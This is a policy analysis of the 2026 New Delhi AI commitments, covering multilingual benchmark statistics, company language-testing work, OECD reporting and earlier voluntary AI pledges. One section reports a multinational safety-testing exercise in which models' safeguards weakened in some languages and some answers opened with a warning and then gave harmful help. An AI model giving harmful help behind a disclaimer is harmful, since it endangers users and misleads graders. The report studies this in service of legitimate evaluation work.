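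With 2,000 questions in each language, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.5 points, and the same gap is about 4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tests. IndQA averages only 190 questions per language, so small differences within one language mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 94 to 92 at the top of Artificial Analysis's Hindi ranking, which is a difference of eight questions on a 400-question test.

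Testers can compare a model's performance in two languages more precisely, without writing more questions, by asking the same questions in both. If the questions differ, one language may get more of the hard ones by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model in two languages.

Suppose the model gets 124 of 200 shared questions right in both languages, 16 right only in Hindi, 4 right only in Marathi and 56 wrong in both. Its scores are again 70% and 64%. But 180 of the questions had the same result in both languages, so the comparison depends on the 20 that differed, and those favoured Hindi by 16 to 4. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, in which d is the difference in score on each question:

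SE = √(variance of d / n)

Here, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the six-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors. That is fairly strong evidence that the model is worse in Marathi, whereas the earlier comparison was inconclusive with the same number of questions per language. The improvement depends on how often the model gets the same result on a question in both languages. If the results had differed on 40 questions instead of 20, splitting 26 to 14, the gap would have been only 1.9 standard errors.

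Published standard errors are often too small. If 200 questions refer to 40 reading passages, a model that misunderstands one passage may get five questions wrong at once, so the test provides less independent evidence than 200 unrelated questions would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. After correction, an apparent gap of 4 standard errors could be between 1.6 and 2.4.

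A larger sample doesn't remove translation errors. If the translation drops the word "except" from one Tamil question in twenty, the model's Tamil score will be too low whether the test has 200 questions or 20,000. Paired comparisons are also vulnerable to these errors, and because they depend on translation, they can't make much use of local questions. A company that wants both a precise comparison and a realistic local test has to run two tests.

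### Safety tests in ten languages

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but this training can be less effective in languages other than English, particularly those with less text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, reports emerging evidence of this.

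The network of AI safety institutes has tried to develop a common way of measuring the problem. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first trial, on one model, in November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). A later exercise focused on languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as its leaders and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The group now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

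*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes started with English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages, including Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi, which native speakers checked. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then judged the answers again.

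On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but each model stayed within about 10 to 15% of its English result. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%.

These results come from old models and are tentative because most languages had a single test run and few reviewers. The findings about method will stay relevant longer. The judging model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 15.0% of Telugu answers and 18.9% of Japanese ones. Most often, an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judging model rated it acceptable because of the warning. In those two languages, the disagreement was at least as large as the typical gap between English and other languages, so a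 test that relied on the judging model alone could have missed a real weakness or reported one that did not exist.

Cultural differences also made the answers harder to grade. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid flat refusals, which would seem impolite, so software that searched for a phrase like "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but reviewers judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested for misuse.

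Sometimes the model could not produce a coherent answer. It answered a Telugu prompt about the family of a man in Yokohama with a nearly incomprehensible reply about film stars and a village in the United States. Such answers are useless but not clearly unsafe, so the institutes had to add a "not applicable" label for them. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should rewrite prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally, and keep human reviewers involved.

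### Two companies, two honest scores

Suppose one signatory runs Global MMLU in Hindi, French and Spanish, grades the answers with the answer key and reports 99% of its English score. Another pays Santali and Odia speakers to write 200 questions in each language about land records and rural clinics, has them mark the answers and reports 52%. Both companies have kept Commitment 2, but their results don't show whose model is better. The second company reported the lower figure even though it did more to serve the commitment's purpose.

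Two developers' results might not be comparable even if both tested Hindi. One could report a score on Global MMLU Lite, where GPT-5 got 91, and the other a score on IndQA, where GPT-5 got 45%. Reporting scores as a share of the English score, as Anthropic does, also makes models harder to compare. A model that gets 60% in English and 59% in Hindi would have a relative score of 98%, while one that gets 90% in English and 81% in Hindi would have a relative score of only 90%, even though it answers far more Hindi questions correctly.

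In NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's 2026 comparison, three signatories each came first on a different test, so each could truthfully claim to lead in Indian languages. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first on a coding test in Indian languages, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B on one benchmark for translating Indian languages into English, and Sarvam's 105B model for usefulness in a chat test.

Readers can see those conflicting results only because one team ran all ten models on the same questions with the same software. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested only models that anyone can download, so their table does not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The signatories could give the public the same kind of comparison for their main products if they agreed on one shared test in addition to their own.

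## What the companies have done on languages, and with which local partners

Most of the language work that the signatories can point to began before Vaishnaw announced the commitments on 19 February 2026. Anthropic's work in India is typical. When it announced its expansion there in October 2025, the company promised better performance in Hindi and nearly a dozen other languages. On 16 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had spent six months collecting better training text in ten languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu.

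Anthropic's own scores only weakly support its claim that this effort improved its models. The documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from February 2026, includes results on MILU, the test built from Indian exams, which covers nine of the ten languages. The average for those nine was 2.0 percentage points higher than the previous Sonnet model's. But the English score rose too, by 1.6 points, and the score in Odia, a language outside the programme, rose by 2.1. A general improvement at exams would produce much the same pattern.

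The tenth language, Urdu, is in neither MILU nor Global MMLU, the other test Anthropic used, so these scores don't show whether Claude's Urdu has improved. Anthropic's current table for developers covers only two of the ten languages, Hindi and Bengali. A developer who wants a Tamil score has to search the much longer documentation for an individual model.

### Anthropic's tests in farming and law

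Exam scores don't reliably show whether Claude can advise a farmer, so Anthropic is also building tests in agriculture and law with four outside groups. Karya, a Bengaluru non-profit, pays people to record speech and to write and label text. It describes itself as an "ethical data company", according to a TIME profile. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) designs ways for the public to help evaluate AI. Digital Green, which advises small farmers, and Adalat AI, which makes software for courts, supply experts in their fields.

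The tests have been slow to appear. A month before the summit, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that it planned to launch "benchmarks with Anthropic" there. In its February post, Anthropic said it was still building the tests and intended to release them. Karya's website describes the evaluation as work in progress and gives no results. Neither the questions nor any scores appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how well Claude does on the tests.

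Adalat AI is also an Anthropic customer. It runs a national WhatsApp helpline where people can look up their court cases, and Anthropic says Claude summarises and translates the court orders. Adalat AI has good reason to look for Claude's mistakes, since a wrong hearing date could make a litigant lose the case. But its own product depends on Claude, so it is not an independent examiner. Tech Policy Press argues that some evaluations should take place at arm's length from the AI companies, and this partnership doesn't meet that standard.

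### Microsoft and Samiksha

Microsoft's main contribution is a test of how well AI models answer the everyday questions of people in India. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes how Microsoft Research India built the test with Karya and the CIP. The test has 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance, in ten Indian languages and Indian English. Microsoft says an earlier project with Karya, Pariksha, collected 90,000 human judgements of AI answers.

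The CIP gives an example of the kind of failure that Samiksha should catch. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want him to go to jail. The chatbot replies in English, cites the law on domestic violence and tells her where to file a complaint. The answer is technically correct, but it doesn't address her dilemma or match her language. A local counsellor might give her a confidential women's helpline number, or explain that she can get a court protection order without sending her husband to jail.

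In Samiksha, native speakers rated answers from 14 models on a scale from 1 to 3. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with an average of 2.68. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, 0.25 points lower. Alibaba is not a signatory to the commitments, and its model scored higher than every rated model from a signatory, including those from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Sarvam.

The ranking shows which answers speakers found clear, locally relevant and trustworthy. It is weaker evidence of accuracy. Workers in the pilot study had struggled to judge whether answers were factually correct, so the researchers asked about trust instead. GPT-5's advice, for example, could have been sound even if its Marathi was awkward.

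Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports the launch of Samiksha's results at an official pre-summit event in December 2025. This work closely matches Commitment 2, though the commitments did not prompt it.

### OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and Amazon

OpenAI built IndQA with Indian experts in ten areas of knowledge and released it on 3 November 2025. Karya lists OpenAI among the AI companies it worked with in 2025 but doesn't describe the project.

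Some of the most detailed scores by language for OpenAI's and Google's models come from Anthropic, a competitor. Its February documentation includes its own tests of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in all the languages of MILU and Global MMLU. On both tests, Gemini's scores in other languages stayed closer to its English score than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. GPT-5.2 Pro also did better than Claude by this measure on Global MMLU, even though Anthropic ran it at medium effort and Claude at maximum.

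Google has put more of its effort into language data. It launched Project Vaani with the Indian Institute of Science to record Indian speech, and Karya recruited about 48,000 people for it before the project ended in 2025. The recordings are free for anyone to use and help developers train models to understand more dialects. Vaani fits Commitment 2 only loosely, because a collection of recordings is not yet a test. Google's Amplify Initiative is a closer fit. According to Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI*, a partnership with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur will produce datasets on subjects such as healthcare and safety in several Indian languages.

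Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, supplied Global MMLU, one of the tests that other signatories now use. At the summit, it also launched models that work in more than 70 languages and can run on local devices, The Asia Group reported. An older Cohere model did badly in Samiksha, but it officially supported only two of its 11 languages.

Samiksha included Meta's Llama models, but this didn't require Meta's participation because anyone can download and test them. It included no Amazon model, and Karya names neither Meta nor Amazon among its leading partners for 2025. Both companies may have tested their models in other languages privately or with different partners.

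### Work in Africa and Latin America

Google piloted Amplify in sub-Saharan Africa before taking it to India. It worked with the AI lab at Makerere University in Uganda, where 155 experts helped write more than 8,000 queries in seven African languages, on subjects including chronic disease and misinformation. That averages over 1,100 queries per language, enough for a fairly precise test if Google used them for testing.

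Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes scores in nine African languages, which are much worse than those in Indian languages. The model scored 16.2 points lower in Igbo than in English, while the gap for its weakest Indian language on MILU was 4.7 points. Anthropic reported "an active research effort" to improve languages with little training text, but the documentation did not name African partners for this work. Anthropic could look for them through Karya, which already provides its platform for projects in Kenya, with Digital Green, and in Ethiopia.

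Latin America has seen even less of this work. The CIP reported that Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka were interested in copying Samiksha, but only Sri Lanka had tried a small version. Global MMLU's 42 languages include Spanish and Portuguese but no indigenous language of the Americas, such as Quechua or Guarani.

### What the Indian signatories contribute

Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket build models for Indian languages, so they would have to test them in those languages even if they had not joined. Commitment 2 does not require them to test in unrelated languages; Sarvam, for example, does not have to test in Swahili. Joining therefore required very little of these companies. It also let them appear alongside Google and OpenAI at an event full of investors and officials, which is probably useful to a small company that hopes for government contracts.

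BharatGen's *BhashaBench V1* (2025) tests models' knowledge of Indian subjects in English and Hindi. BharatGen published the questions and code, so other developers can use them. Models did better in English than in Hindi in every field. They were fairly strong on cyber law and international finance but weak on seed science, human rights and Panchakarma, a treatment in traditional Indian medicine. Seed science matters to far more Indians than international finance does, but models probably have much less text about Indian seeds to learn from.

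An extension, *BhashaBench-Multi*, covers agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda (traditional Indian medicine) in all 22 official languages. A foreign company could use it to start testing its model in Santali or Maithili, which MILU and IndQA leave out. Bhat and colleagues left BharatGen's own small model out of their human ratings because its Hindi answers were inconsistent, which shows why such tests are needed.

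Sarvam AI made a more modest contribution with *arc-indic*, a translation of an American set of school science questions into ten Indian languages. Like other translated tests, it measures little local knowledge, and users had downloaded it from the government's AI platform only 83 times.

Most of the tests described so far use only text. Gnani.ai, which launched a speech recognition model at the summit, could help fill that gap. A farmer who can't read easily will speak to a chatbot, perhaps from a noisy field and in a dialect with no standard spelling. A public test built from recordings like that would help every signatory. Soket's contribution is less clear.

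The Indian companies also share a supplier, Karya, with the foreign ones. Karya gathers speech that goes to Sarvam and to public Indian datasets, according to Shaastra, the magazine of IIT Madras, and it works for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The "local ecosystems" in the commitment therefore depend heavily on one organisation. If Karya's workers have similar habits or blind spots, several companies' tests could have the same gaps.

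### What has happened since February

| Date | Signatory | Work | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2025 | Sarvam | School science test in ten Indian languages | Questions |
| October 2025 | BharatGen | Test of Indian subjects in English and Hindi | Questions and scores |
| 3 November 2025 | OpenAI | IndQA | Scores |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Samiksha | Scores |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Language tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scores by language |
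| 16 February 2026 | Anthropic | Farming and law tests, already under way | No results |
| **19 February 2026** | | **Announcement of the commitments** | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Study of Claude's answers in 20 languages | Findings |
| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic | Plan for a lab in India | Opening due in early 2027 |

*One Model, Many Personalities*, by hilaryan, says Anthropic's July study used 309,815 real conversations with three Claude models. Business Today's *Anthropic study puts Hindi among Claude's warmest languages* (2026) reported that Claude tended to be warmer in Hindi and Arabic and to put more weight on accuracy and precision in English and Russian.

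A mother who asks in Hindi how much medicine to give a child needs as precise an answer as someone who asks in English, though Hindi speakers may like the warmer tone. The study gives testers a reason to check whether Hindi speakers get worse advice. It can't show whether they do, because it compared the values that Claude's answers expressed and did not grade the answers as right or wrong.

Anthropic has also kept languages in its routine testing, including for Claude Opus 5. Its planned lab in India will start with a small team of engineers who help public bodies and non-profits use AI, including in local-language services for farmers, teachers and health workers, according to IANS's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). The first projects could include government portals, an Anthropic executive told Hindustan Times in *Anthropic to set up India lab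 to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). The lab would have to test Claude in those languages before relying on it, but Anthropic has not announced a new evaluation.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to do all of this anyway, so it is hard to credit the commitments with much of it.

### Who writes the questions, and what they earn

Samiksha shows most clearly how such partnerships work. Researchers first interviewed 14 civil society organisations about what people ask them. Karya then paid native speakers to write questions from their own lives. One asked in Kannada how to control diabetes without tablets. Language experts rejected questions that were vague, contained personal details or read like an exam paper. Native speakers later graded the answers, using rules that drew on the organisations' advice. According to Tech Policy Press, contributors to the health section included India's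 village health workers, who know the words people use and how long an answer they want.

The speakers earned well above the minimum wage, but the civil society organisations received nothing for their time. That is hard to justify when Microsoft is one of the partners. The organisations contributed knowledge that the researchers could not easily have found elsewhere, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of resources can keep such groups out of AI testing. Half of the organisations had already released chatbots of their own, so they could at least use the results.

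Karya says in a job advertisement that its workers earn at least 20 times the Indian minimum wage, presumably by the hour. Few can live on this pay because the work is occasional. By early 2026, Karya had signed up 134,565 workers and paid $3.2 million in wages in total, or about $24 per person, although some may not have done any tasks. The workers Karya features in its report had earned between $333 and $1,500.

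Karya and the Aapti Institute, a research organisation, have also written a code of conduct that covers fair pay, informed consent and complaints. Anthropic's announcement of the farming and law tests gives no rates of pay for the workers or the expert partners.

### Who owns a test, and who may see it

Sarvam released its science questions under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt them, even commercially, as long as they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Anthropic has promised to make its farming and law tests available, but its announcement doesn't specify a licence or an owner. Under an open licence, the people who wrote the questions would normally receive no further payment when companies used their work.

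Publishing a test also makes it less reliable over time. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may have memorised the answers. Even a private test can leak, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question a tester sends. Bhat and colleagues therefore favoured models they could download and run themselves. The exception was GPT-5, which they used through Microsoft's cloud service.

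The danger is greatest for multiple-choice tests such as *BhashaBench-Multi*, where a model only has to memorise a letter for each question. Samiksha's questions have no single correct answer, so there is less to memorise, but a developer could still train a model on good replies to them.

Keeping a test private protects it for longer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds it. If Anthropic kept its farming questions to itself and reported that Claude did well, nobody else could check. Releasing the questions later would only partly solve this, because Anthropic plans to use the work to improve its models, which would give Claude a head start over Gemini and ChatGPT. Anthropic could publish most of the questions and let Karya keep the rest private and use them to test each company's new models on the same terms.

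## How companies report on their commitments, and what happens if they do not

The signatories announce their usage statistics and language tests on their own websites, in whatever form they choose. The closest they have to a shared place to report on both commitments is a questionnaire run by the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. The questionnaire is a year older than the commitments, and India did not create it.

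### From Hiroshima to version 2.0

The questionnaire began with the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, traces its history to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 started at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By December, ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks and reporting publicly. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, and the OECD then designed one.

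The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, mostly with open text boxes. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round brought in 25 reports. The organisations that submitted them ranged from OpenAI to a preparatory school in South Korea.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) wanted to simplify reporting, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or use other people's, and symbols show which questions suit each role. Checkboxes have replaced many text boxes.

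The OECD also wrote the New Delhi commitments into version 2.0 of the framework. It had discussed the framework at the summit on 17 February, two days before Vaishnaw's announcement, in a session it hosted with Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft. According to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, Microsoft also worked with the informal task force that developed version 2.0, so at least one signatory helped to write the questions it would later answer.

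### How little a "yes" need contain

For Commitment 1, the OECD asks in question 20 whether an organisation publishes statistics from anonymised, aggregated usage data, and whether it contributes to international cooperation on the subject. It provides only one set of "Yes", "No" and "Not applicable" boxes for both, so a company that does only one of these has no clear way to answer. The question also drops the word "taxonomized", so a company could probably answer "Yes" without sorting its data by task. Any organisation that ticks "Yes" must then supply links or describe what it publishes.

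Commitment 2 has a single checkbox, one of 18 under question 2, with a space for details. The question is about finding vulnerabilities, incidents, risks and misuse, so it is an odd place to report a test of whether a chatbot gives useful crop advice in Tamil. There is no "No" option, so if a company leaves the box blank, readers can't tell whether the company does no such testing or overlooked the box.

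Suppose a company called Kaveri AI has a chatbot with two million users. The company answers "Yes" to question 20 and links to a blog post whose one chart shows that 40% of users' messages are about work. Under question 2, it ticks the language box and writes "Hindi and Spanish, with a university partner".

Even if both answers are true, a labour ministry could not learn from them which countries the messages came from or what the work was. A Hindi speaker could not learn how many questions Kaveri asked, how well the model did, or whether the university wrote the test or only hosted it. Kaveri could have run the test once, with 50 questions, two years earlier. If it later deleted the blog post, its "Yes" would stay on the OECD's website with a link that no longer worked.

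OpenAI could also answer "Yes" and link to its Signals data. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* counts 111 countries in that data with complete estimates of the share of messages from users aged 35 and over. A tally of answers would count Kaveri's chart and OpenAI's tables as one "Yes" each.

Kaveri could make its language answer far more useful in two sentences. It could report that in March it asked its model 400 questions in Hindi about crop insurance, that farm advisers wrote the questions and marked the answers, and that 61% of the answers were acceptable, up from 55% a year earlier. Version 2.0 has fields for "Tools used / Metrics used" throughout, but a respondent can name a benchmark there and leave out the score.

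### Which signatories have filed

Six of the eleven known signatories have filed at least one report, counting Cohere's first report in 2026. The table combines the OECD's register as of November 2026 with Bogen and colleagues' page counts for the first round.

| Signatory | First round (2025) | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Third quarter |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Third quarter |
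| Google | 28 pages | Probably second quarter |
| Amazon | 23 pages | None |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Second quarter |
| Cohere | None | Third quarter |
| Meta | None | None |
| Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket | None | None |

Google probably submitted a 2026 report. One new American entry in the register has no name, and it is very likely Google's because the company's 2025 entry has no name either.

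The first-round reports contain no answers about the New Delhi commitments, because the OECD had not yet written questions about them. Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere had pledged to use version 2.0 and filed for the quarter after its launch. Anthropic filed for the quarter in which the OECD changed versions, and the register doesn't record which version it used.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had good grounds to answer "Yes" to question 20, since they regularly publish usage statistics. Cohere is not known to publish them, though its Global MMLU test gives it strong grounds to tick the language box.

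The four Indian signatories could report if they wanted to. Infosys, which is not a signatory, has filed twice from India. In the first round, however, the rules excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Global South countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

Anthropic's first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), shows that a company can answer every question and still tell readers little. When asked whether it uses incident reports to find risks, the company answered "Yes" without explanation, though the form asked for no more. For several other questions, the report refers readers to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a page on the company's website.

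Anthropic has since changed that page. It now mentions testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the American institute took in June 2025, after Anthropic filed its report in April. Readers who follow the report's link therefore see a later account of the company's practices and can't easily tell what was true when it reported.

### Nobody checks the answers

The OECD publishes every report in full without reviewing or verifying it. Each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its answers. Participants can be recognised under a "HAIP brand", but the OECD states that this recognition is not an endorsement of their practices or a certification that they follow the code of conduct.

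A company that does not report faces no penalty either. By late May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report using version 2.0, but by 19 November only about 21 of them had a 2026 report in the register. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. They can still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. The only consequence of missing its target date of 1 September was exclusion from its next analysis.

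Meta has never submitted the OECD's questionnaire. This does not break the New Delhi commitments, because the passages the OECD quotes do not require signatories to complete it.

Companies have also resisted closer comparison. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations and found objections to a proposed system for ranking or scoring the reports. These objections are understandable, since a company with a candid report could rank below one that described its plans as achievements. But without scoring, readers have to work through dozens of documents to find out what each company does.

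### What Brookings proposed and what version 2.0 changed

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. The large developers, which face the most public scrutiny, sometimes gave the least detail and relied on documents they had already published.

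The OECD (2025) had been more positive about largely the same reports, saying that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The Brookings reading is safer, because unverified descriptions can't establish that a system has become more secure. Brookings also has ties to the industry, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors and one of the study's contributors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out.

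The study appeared in January 2026, four months before version 2.0, which matches some of its proposals.

| Proposal | In version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Different guidance for developers and deployers | Yes, with symbols beside the questions |
| A mix of structured and open questions | Yes |
| Details of board oversight and of who decides on a release | Yes |
| Numerical results | Fields for tools and metrics, but no required scores |
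| Full answers in place of bare links | No; a link is enough on usage statistics |
| Disclosure of who audited the report and what they found | No, though there is a box for independent red teaming (simulated attacks) |
| Filters for type and size of organisation | No; the register offers keyword, country and reporting period |

The OECD has mostly made the form easier to complete and the answers easier to compare, but it has done much less to help readers check whether the answers are true. Requiring a score and the partner's name for Commitment 2 would have added little to the form, and either one would have exposed an answer with as little substance as Kaveri's.

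### Seoul: a deadline that worked once

The Seoul safety commitments of 2024 are a fair guide to what many of the same companies do when a promise has a deadline. According to the text in AGORA, each signatory undertook to assess the severe risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company had to set all this out in a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

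By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. The deadline probably helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, so at least seven appeared in the first three months of that year.

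In December 2025 METR still counted twelve companies with frameworks. Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published nothing that METR recognised as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes all eight as having failed to honour their commitment, though the Seoul text set no penalty for this.

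All seven foreign companies known to have joined in New Delhi are among the twelve that published, which is a reason to expect that most will have some usage statistics to show by the Geneva summit.

The companies' record on the Seoul commitments is a limited guide to how good their New Delhi statistics will be, because several met the Seoul deadline with a document that lacked what they had promised. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, although thresholds were central to the Seoul text. Cohere's framework also had no conditions for halting development or deployment.

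*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated all twelve frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to about a third for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores. Many of the promises were also too vague to tell whether the company had kept them.

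Publishing a framework is also a poor guide to a company's overall safety record. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to both xAI and Mistral, though only xAI had appeared on METR's list.

The Seoul commitments had one lasting effect, or at least were followed by a similar law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, including how they define thresholds. These companies previously risked only embarrassment if they broke their promises, but now they have a legal duty. The Seoul text was not solely responsible for the law, but by 2025 legislators had a dozen examples to work from. Nobody has yet turned the New Delhi commitments into law in the same way.

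### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

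The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One was whether a company had an insider threat detection programme. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found sufficient evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

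The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Cohere 43% and Apple 13%. All of these companies except Apple joined the New Delhi commitments as foreign signatories, and those seven averaged 70%, well above the overall figure.

These scores measure public evidence, which is not quite the same as conduct. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would score zero, and secrecy is sometimes reasonable in security. Protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

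Other scores were generous. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half of the companies got the points only because they made no models that produced either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

The study also can't show how much of what the companies did was due to the promise. The first seven to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that followed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Companies that meet the New Delhi commitments may likewise be doing what they would have done anyway.

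Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on how the White House designed the commitments. It did not specify what evidence would count as success and created no way to monitor progress. The researchers recommend precise goals, promises that fit each company's business, and a public report within about six months on what the company has done and what it changed as a result.

By that timetable, the New Delhi signatories would have reported by 19 August 2026. They can report through the OECD's questionnaire, whereas the White House never provided a place to report. But none of the questionnaire's questions covers whether a company did anything differently because of the commitments, which appear only in the endnotes.

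Outsiders could apply the same scoring method to the New Delhi commitments with little work, though it could only test companies against what they promised. The passages the OECD quotes yield perhaps five yes-or-no indicators: published usage statistics, a breakdown by task, tests in several languages, a local partner in writing the tests, and a local partner in running them. Scoring eleven companies would take 55 decisions, compared with 480 in the White House study.

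### Why India prefers voluntary measures

India chose this approach deliberately. On 15 February 2026, four days before Vaishnaw's announcement, the government summarised its policy in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution. The drafting committee thought existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime could deal with many of the risks. It recommended voluntary measures to reduce them, supported by standards, audits and incentives.

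Amlan Mohanty gives further reasons for voluntary codes in a paper on AI self-regulation published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Such codes free a stretched bureaucracy to concentrate on the riskiest uses, and they let officials see how companies behave before anyone drafts a law. They also suit a government that wants AI companies to invest. Mohanty interviewed more than a dozen experts and found broad support for self-regulation among officials, companies and civil society, but no agreement on whether it should cover high-risk uses.

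The guidelines acknowledge that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that firms need "meaningful pressure to comply". Their action plan leaves room for India to amend its laws in the medium term and pass new ones later.

### Contracts as an incentive

Mohanty's most practical suggestion is that India could require companies to adopt voluntary codes before they can win public contracts or receive funding from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a good Hiroshima report in a company's favour when they buy AI. Neither proposal is specific to the New Delhi commitments, which came later.

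A strict requirement is hard to reconcile with Mohanty's own definition of self-regulation, under which companies must be free to stay out. A small developer that depends on state contracts would have no real choice. A preference is milder. For example, a ministry could score bids for a farmers' chatbot out of 100 and add five points for published test results in the farmers' languages. A bidder with 81 points before the bonus and good evidence in Marathi would then beat one with 84 points and no such evidence.

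The effect would vary widely between signatories. The IndiaAI Mission has gathered more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and offers them at subsidised prices. Access to them could matter a lot to an Indian start-up. Google and Microsoft have their own data centres, so they would respond only to large contracts.

If the ministry gave the five-point bonus for a signature or a tick on the OECD's form, Kaveri would qualify with its two languages and its unnamed university. The ministry would do better to give every bidder the same Marathi test and write the required score into the contract. If the chatbot then fell short, the ministry could withhold payment or go to court, neither of which it can do over a promise made in New Delhi.

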